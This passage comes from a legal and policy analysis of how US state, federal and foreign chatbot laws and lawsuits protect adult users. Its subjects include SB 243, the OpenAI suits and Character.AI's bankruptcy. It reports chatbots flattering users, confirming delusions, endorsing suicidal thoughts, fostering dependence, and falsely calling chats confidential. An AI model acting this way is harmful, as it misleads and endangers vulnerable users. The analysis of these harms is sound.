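Even the easiest limits need careful wording. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bars a chatbot from encouraging a minor to keep their interactions secret, but an adult living with an abusive partner might need that advice. A rule for adults should allow advice on privacy but stop a chatbot from steering people away from doctors, crisis services or trusted friends.

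California bars chatbots from encouraging minors to drink alcohol. Applying this rule to adults could stop a chatbot from recommending a wine with dinner. The state also bars general-purpose chatbots from trying to diagnose or treat a minor's health problems. Many adults use chatbots to understand symptoms between appointments, and a complete ban could leave some of them without advice.

Flattery is a harder case because it may contribute to delusions at any age. New York prohibits it without defining it, while California prohibits "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". California's wording is better because it allows ordinary encouragement. But the problem in a delusional conversation is often agreement rather than praise. A chatbot could confirm a user's belief that his neighbours were spying on him without flattering him. For adults, regulators could require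 operators to test how often a chatbot confirms false beliefs in long conversations, and to reduce that rate.

New York's ban on using personal information from earlier sessions would be a poor rule for adults, because it could hide warning signs of suicide. California's time limits would restrict millions of adults who use chatbots without difficulty, though a law could require operators to offer optional limits.

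Limits on data would be much easier to extend to adults, because an adult loses nothing useful if an operator can't sell a record of their suicidal thoughts. The model bill by Winters and colleagues would give users of every age similar protection.

### How general-purpose chatbots can fall outside the laws

These protections matter less if they don't cover the chatbots most adults use. Whether a law covers a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT depends largely on whether the law defines the chatbots it covers by what they can do or by what their makers designed them for.

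California defines companion chatbots by what the system can do, and Eichen and Leong expect the definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots. Washington's definition is slightly broader because it has no requirement about social needs. A chatbot for business tasks can also lose its exemption in Washington if it sustains a relationship with the user and tends to stir emotion.

New York's 2025 law is narrower. It covers systems "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" by doing three things together:

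- remembering earlier interactions to personalise later ones
- asking unprompted questions about emotions
- keeping up a dialogue about personal matters.

The New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) also exempts any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is such a system, no matter how many people confide in it.

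This definition also creates an awkward incentive. If an operator stopped its companion from asking unprompted emotional questions, the companion might be less intrusive, but the operator might also escape the law, including the duty to have a crisis protocol.

New York's 2026 law removes most of this gap for minors. It covers any generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in natural language. A productivity tool is exempt only if it can't respond on other topics, so ChatGPT is not exempt. But the 2026 law leaves the 2025 law unchanged. If a court accepted that ChatGPT was mainly a productivity tool, the 2026 law would still protect a 17-year-old in New York who used it, but her mother would have no right under state law to a crisis protocol.

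Oregon's definition also refers to what a system is designed to simulate, so operators of general-purpose chatbots may argue that it doesn't cover them. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have wider laws that cover any chatbot that "simulates human conversation and interaction". All twelve laws except Hawaii's still exempt chatbots for business use or other narrow purposes.

Companies have tried to influence which chatbots these laws cover. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho with the law Oregon had just passed. The bills had a similar structure, but all except Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service. That exemption could have benefited Google or Meta, since both put chatbots inside products people already use for other things.

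Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. The similar wording suggests some coordination, but it doesn't show who wrote the exemption. Google didn't respond to Transformer's questions. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that includes Google, said he had seen no model bill.

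The debate over these bills was mostly about children, but the exemption would have affected adults too. An exempt operator would have had no duty under the bill to prevent replies that prompted suicidal thoughts in anyone. The exemption might have covered the kind of Meta chatbot that the stroke survivor set out to meet.

Some of these bills did not become law in that form. Arizona was not among the twelve states by September, and Nebraska passed a different bill. Hawaii's bill became law without the usual exceptions for business use and narrow functions. So a company's support for a bill is weak evidence of what the final law exempts.

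At the federal level, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* calls for notices that chatbots are not sentient, a ban on game-like rewards, and protocols that pause a conversation about self-harm and direct the user to help. It lists these measures under protecting minors, but none of them depends on the user being young. The sentience notice would also address a false belief that most state notices for adults don't mention.

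### Federal bills

Congress has concentrated on children too. The GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors, does include some protection for adults. As its sponsors introduced it in October 2025, chatbots would have to remind every user at least every 30 minutes that they were not human. But most of the newer bills offer adults little or nothing:

- The CHATBOT Act, from Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, would require "family accounts" through which parents could control their children's use, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026).
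- The SAFE KIDS Act would set federal rules on child safety, privacy and parental control. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) reports that it responds partly to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support.
- A bill from Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted would stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

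The House of Representatives passed a package of online child-safety measures on June 29, 2026. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that the package's future was unclear because it differed from Senate versions. In August, a Senate committee advanced four child-safety proposals, some of which dealt with chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

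None of these proposals appears to have become law. The AI LEAD Act would do more for adults, because it would let any consumer harmed by an AI system sue. In late October, Levy wrote that Congress was still doing little to regulate AI and that President Trump had warned states not to regulate it either. For now, how much laws written specifically for chatbots protect an adult depends mostly on the state they live in.

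### Rules outside the United States

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system also materially distorts the person's behaviour, whether or not the company intended this, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

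Someone with schizophrenia or dementia could probably rely on the word "disability". A recently bereaved or lonely person would have more difficulty, since neither condition clearly fits the list. Because of the requirement of significant harm, a companion that exploited a man's bipolar disorder to turn him against his treatment might break the law, but one that used his illness to keep him talking for another minute probably wouldn't.

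Article 5 also bans manipulative and deceptive techniques, whether or not the person is vulnerable. This could help healthy adults, but the ban again requires a serious effect on their behaviour and significant harm. A regulator might therefore struggle to act against a small trick that a chatbot uses on millions of people.

The Act's disclosure duty, due to apply from August 2026, requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Like California's test, the duty may do little for an adult whose judgment is impaired, and it doesn't require a crisis protocol.

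The UK's Online Safety Act mainly covers search services and services where users share content with one another, so a companion chatbot that talks only to its own user can fall outside it. In February 2026, the government announced plans to close this gap for illegal content. This could help adults as well as children, because the Act's duties on illegal content apply whatever the user's age and cover material that encourages suicide. Australia's industry codes, which began to apply to companion chatbots in March 2026, focus on keeping sexual and self-harm content away from children.

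China's internet regulator proposed much stronger intervention in a December 2025 draft on human-like AI services. If a user explicitly expressed an intention to attempt suicide or self-harm, a person would have to take over the conversation, and the operator would have to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Users would also get a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Operators would have to help older users set up an emergency contact and could not offer them a chatbot that imitated a relative. The final rules may differ.

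The Chinese draft would bring a human into a crisis, which none of the American protocols clearly requires. But it would do so without asking for the user's consent at the time, as should normally happen with adults, and the person contacted could be an abusive relative. Its special rules for older people would protect some adults with dementia, but they would also treat many competent people as if they needed help. For example, a 75-year-old man might want to hear a chatbot imitate his late wife's voice, and his age alone is a poor reason to refuse him.

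## Can courts and regulators make these protections effective?

Courts and regulators have so far done little to enforce protections for adults. Many adults and families have sued, but none appears to have won damages at trial, and public authorities have concentrated on children. The threat of a large judgment may still push companies to make their products safer, but it is much weaker against a company that has run out of money, as Character.AI has.

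| Route | What someone must prove | What they can win | Results for adults so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private suit under California's SB 243 | The operator broke the law, and this injured the claimant | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater; a court order; legal fees | No known ruling |
| Product-liability or wrongful-death suit | A defect or carelessness was a substantial cause of the harm | Compensation, sometimes punitive damages | Suits pending against OpenAI and Google |
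| Action by a state attorney general | The company broke a chatbot law or misled consumers | Court orders and penalties, sometimes refunds | Nine states are suing OpenAI, with an emphasis on children |
| Action by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A practice was unfair or deceptive | Mostly orders to change a practice or delete data | No known order about companion chatbots |
| Action by a data-protection authority | The company used personal data unlawfully | Fines and orders | Italy fined Replika's maker €5 million |

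### Suing under California's chatbot law

SB 243 includes a private right of action, so an injured person can sue without waiting for a public authority. Suppose a woman tells a companion app that she wants to die, and the operator has no crisis protocol. She can probably prove a violation easily, but to recover more than the minimum she must also prove what harm this caused. If the operator had a protocol that failed, even the violation is harder to prove, because the law requires operators to maintain a protocol, not to ensure that it always works. A man whose delusions grew for months without any mention of suicide may have no claim.

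The minimum award is unclear because the law doesn't define what counts as one violation. If the woman had 200 conversations while the app had no protocol, a court might award her $1,000 for the missing protocol or $200,000 by counting each conversation. The law took effect too late to cover the events behind the November 2025 suits against OpenAI, so those claimants have to rely on older law.

### Whether a chatbot is a product and its output is speech

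The claimants mainly use product liability, the law on injuries from defective goods. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that they allege ChatGPT was unreasonably dangerous because it reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. Such a claim doesn't require proof that OpenAI was careless. Under one California test, once a claimant shows that a design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A family could cite ChatGPT for Teens as evidence that OpenAI was able to build a safer product. OpenAI could reply that adults would lose features they value.

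These rules apply only if a chatbot counts as a product. *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of university slides, distinguishes products from services and expression, where the law is much less favourable to injured people.

The best-known ruling on this comes from the suit that Sewell Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, brought against Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in central Florida let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

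That reasoning doesn't depend on the user's age, so adults can use it too. But it was an early ruling by one trial court, and other courts don't have to follow it. The parties settled and the court dismissed the case in October 2026, according to Jones (2026), *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*. No appeal court will therefore review the ruling.

Conway's distinction between design and expression is also hard to apply to the adults' claims. Sycophancy results from how a company trains its model, so it looks like a design defect, but users encounter it only as words. If a court ruled that those words were protected speech, claimants would find it much harder to hold the company liable for them.

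OpenAI has raised a free speech defense in a case about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The widow of a man killed there alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. She has told the court that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. A ruling for her might not help the family of someone who died by suicide, because courts have long distinguished practical help with a crime from the expression of ideas, and a chatbot's affectionate agreement with a suicidal person is harder to classify.

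### Suicide as a separate cause

Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one person liable for another's suicide. A California appeal court explained in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960) that a careless defendant normally isn't liable if the person who died could still understand and control the decision, because the suicide then counts as a separate cause. The defendant can be liable if the carelessness produced a mental condition in which the person couldn't resist the impulse.

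This may be why it matters how families describe the harm. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) says that Zane Shamblin's family accuses ChatGPT of causing his mental illness as well as his suicide. If they can prove that it caused the illness, it becomes much easier to prove that it caused the suicide. But proving that a chatbot caused an illness is difficult for the same reasons that the psychiatric evidence is hard to interpret, and a user's earlier suicidal thoughts would help the company's defense.

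Another precedent concerns people who fail to prevent a suicide. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's Supreme Court held that church counsellors had no legal duty to refer a suicidal 24-year-old to a psychiatrist. OpenAI could argue that a chatbot owes its users no more than a pastor does. The families can answer that ChatGPT made matters worse as well as failing to help. SB 243's duty to refer suicidal users also weakens the comparison in newer cases.

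Companies also argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm. In the Florida shooting case, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This defence is weaker when a user has told the chatbot that they plan to end their life.

### An adult's own choices and the terms of service

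An adult who ignored repeated advice to get help may be found partly at fault. In California, this usually reduces an award rather than cancelling it. If a jury valued a family's loss at $2 million and assigned 30% of the fault to the user, the family would receive $1.4 million. Juries can also reduce awards for teenagers, but they compare a minor with a reasonable person of the same age, so the same behaviour will often cost an adult's family more.

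This rule could be harsh on someone who was psychotic. The company may argue he chose to talk to its chatbot for 12 hours a day, while his family may argue the chatbot helped destroy his ability to choose. A jury would need evidence of when he lost that ability, such as dated chat logs and medical records.

Companies can also use their terms of service as a defence. In the case of 16-year-old Adam Raine, OpenAI argued that he had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms. But California courts don't let a seller use contract terms to escape strict liability for a defective product, and misuse is a weak defence if the company should have expected it. OpenAI would struggle to argue that such conversations were unexpected, because it has published an estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning.

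Terms of service can also send disputes to private arbitration, where the public may never see the evidence. An arbitration clause that only the user accepted usually doesn't bind relatives who sue for wrongful death in California, but it might bind a user who survived psychosis and sues on their own behalf. Since January 2026, a California law has barred companies from arguing in their defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

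### Where the adult suits against OpenAI stand

None of the adult suits appears to have reached a verdict. In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, including all seven of the November 2025 suits (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, court order, 2026). The cases came from several counties and share common questions of law and fact, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. The number had grown to 33 by December 1, 2026, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still finding out whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

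Coordination saves each family from having to argue every preliminary point alone. It also means that one decision on whether ChatGPT is a product could help or damage most of the cases. Even without a verdict, the suits may force OpenAI to hand over internal safety tests and records of what its systems flagged. A settlement would pay families sooner, but those documents might then stay secret.

### What public authorities have done

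A public authority can act without proving that a chatbot caused a particular death. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it had claimed its harmful products were safe. Florida had filed a similar suit in June, so nine state courts may consider many of the same claims at once, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

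These suits emphasise risks to children and promises made to parents. But they accuse OpenAI of falsely calling ChatGPT trustworthy in general, and they give examples of it encouraging delusions, failing to discourage suicide and giving dangerous medical advice. The states also treat sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as ways to make users dependent. If the states win on these points, the resulting orders could protect adults too.

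In 2025, attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including Luka and Nomi. According to the State of Connecticut, they described harm to "vulnerable populations" and asked for safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings. The letter can't compel the companies to take these steps.

New York's attorney general has a stronger tool for adults. The state's 2025 law, an all-user rule, allows penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Only the attorney general can seek them, and the money goes to suicide prevention, not to the injured user. No penalty under the law appears to have been announced yet. If a court counted one violation a day, the maximum would be about $5.5 million a year. That is less than Character.AI was losing each month before its bankruptcy, which was $8 million to $9 million according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in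 bankruptcy auction* (2026). The penalties would be negligible for OpenAI, although a court order to change ChatGPT could matter a great deal.

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices anywhere in the United States. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. A company would argue that an adult can avoid injury by closing the app, but that is less convincing if the app sends a lonely person messages pleading with them to stay. The test for deception can also take vulnerability into account. When a company aims a claim at a particular group, such as people who are terminally ill, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

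In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they tested and monitored companion chatbots. The inquiry was a study focused on children and teenagers, and the FTC did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

In January 2025, the Tech Justice Law Project and two youth groups asked the FTC to investigate Replika on behalf of users more generally. They alleged that Replika's advertising made unsupported claims about the chatbot's benefits and that its design encouraged emotional dependence. The FTC doesn't appear to have brought a case in response.

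Italy's data-protection authority has come closest to penalising a company over vulnerable adults. When it blocked Replika from using Italians' data in February 2023, it cited risks to emotionally vulnerable people as well as to children. In 2025 it fined Replika's developer, Luka, €5 million, but for lacking a proper legal basis to process users' data, explaining its practices badly and failing to check ages. The case was easier to prove because the authority didn't have to decide whether Replika had made anyone ill. It also meant that Luka could fix all three faults without changing how the companion behaves.

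### What Character.AI's bankruptcy left for injured people

Character.AI is the best test so far of whether financial pressure can make companies safer. It faced lawsuits by families, investigations by several states and heavy publicity, and ended open-ended chat for minors. It later filed for bankruptcy in Delaware, on October 12, 2026.

The lawsuits may have contributed to Character.AI's bankruptcy filing, but they were probably not the only cause. The chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company blamed high development costs and had more than $50 million in debt.

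On December 2, Character.AI announced the result of its auction in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed the month before, won the consumer platform with a bid worth over $32 million. Disney won a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property for $20 million. The News International reports that $24.7 million of the winning bid is cash. Adding Disney's payment brings the total to $44.7 million, which is less than Character.AI's reported debt even before lawyers' and bankers' fees.

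The families who settled did so before these results were known, and the parties don't appear to have published how much Character.AI paid. People who have not yet settled are in a worse position. A bankruptcy filing normally halts suits against the company, and *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says Character.AI wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. If the court agrees, someone injured by a Character.AI chatbot in 2025 probably couldn't sue the new owner. They would have to share what is left with the other creditors.

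That amount could be small. In a hypothetical case, if $40 million remained after fees and creditors of equal rank, including injured users, were owed $150 million, each would receive about 27 cents per dollar owed. A family with a $5 million claim would get about $1.3 million. Insurance might add to this, and families can still pursue other defendants, as Garcia did with Google.

Large awards are therefore a weak deterrent for a start-up that expects either to grow quickly or to fail. Lawmakers could require operators to carry liability insurance, as they do for drivers. Insurers would then have a reason to charge more for a chatbot that performed badly in crisis tests, but they might refuse to cover the riskiest companies.

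### What happens to adults' conversations

The sale also shows how much less protection adults can get in practice. Under the announced terms, the buyer will receive adults' accounts and chat histories, but no accounts or data of users under 18. A 19-year-old's conversations with a "therapist" character would therefore move to a new owner, as would those of any minor who had successfully claimed to be an adult.

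Character.AI says this is not a sale of data to a data buyer, because the new owner will keep the service running and users will keep their characters and chats. That continuity is valuable to adults who would grieve if a companion disappeared. The company could preserve it and still give users a say over who holds their data by letting them delete their chats before the sale closes.

Forty-two attorneys general objected to an earlier version of the deal, in which the same buyer offered $10 million. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) reports their objections that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and could pass the chats to another owner without telling anyone. The data includes risk scores that the company gave to users it flagged. The states wanted the court to reject those terms, or at least to exclude children's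 chats and "other sensitive data". The company has now agreed to leave out minors' data, perhaps because of this pressure, but its announcement mentions no exclusion for adults' sensitive chats.

Users had some reason to expect more privacy. The company said in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information for money, but the US Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous" because other parts suggested that the company could sell at least some chats. When users asked a chatbot whether their conversations were private, it called itself a "safe, confidential space", according to *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026).

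The court ordered an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) says the ombudsman must report on the risks and propose protections before any assets are transferred. As of December 5, the court had not approved either sale. Judge Brendan Shannon has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8, and the company hopes to complete both sales around December 31.

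Deleting the chats might not remove them from the AI models, which the buyer would also get. Jones notes that models can retain personal information from their training data, and that the FTC has ordered companies to destroy models they built with unlawfully obtained data. It issued such an order in 2022 against WW International and its children's health app, Kurbo. This kind of order would remove the benefit of breaking the law, but it could also destroy the companions that adults rely on.

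The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) says the states fear that a buyer could reverse Character.AI's voluntary limits for minors. A buyer could reverse voluntary protections for adults just as easily. A legal duty such as SB 243's crisis protocol, however, would apply to any new owner. This is a strong reason to write the most important protections into law.

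### What regulators can observe

Regulators can't enforce a crisis protocol well if they don't know when it fails. New York requires no regular reports, so its attorney general has to rely on complaints, journalists, lawsuits and investigations. California will also have yearly counts of crisis referrals, which SB 243 requires.

The number of referrals is a poor measure of safety. In the earlier example of a million users, the less accurate detector would produce about 11,300 referrals and the better one about 2,350, although both would catch the same 1,350 people in crisis. The operator with the better detector would therefore appear to be doing less. Neither count would include the 150 people in crisis whom each detector missed. A rise from one year to the next could come from more users, more distress or more false alarms.

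Test conversations would reveal much more, without compromising anyone's privacy. Auditors could open ordinary adult accounts without telling the operator and play people in crisis over several days. If a chatbot failed in 10% of such conversations, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one failure. About 385 conversations would be enough to estimate the failure rate to within three percentage points. Auditors could repeat the tests after every major update and include growing delusions and attempts to say goodbye, which referral counts leave out.

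Auditors would still need some real conversations, because test scripts miss things that people write. Reading conversations at random would be inefficient, since clinicians would expect to find only one or two users in crisis among 10,000 whom the detector in the example hadn't flagged. They could instead use a second, more sensitive detector to pick out likely misses, then read those conversations inside the operator's systems with names removed.

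The law could also require operators to report serious incidents. When American drug companies learn of a serious and unexpected health problem in someone who took their drug, they must report it to the regulator within 15 days, whether or not the drug caused it. A similar rule for chatbots could cover deaths, suicide attempts and psychiatric admissions that users or families report. Operators would have to keep the relevant chat logs and record which version of the model was running, even if they later sold the business or closed. These reports would miss many cases and include some that the chatbot didn't cause. But if operators gave the ages of the users affected and the total number of users in each age group, regulators could begin to compare reported harm among adults and minors.
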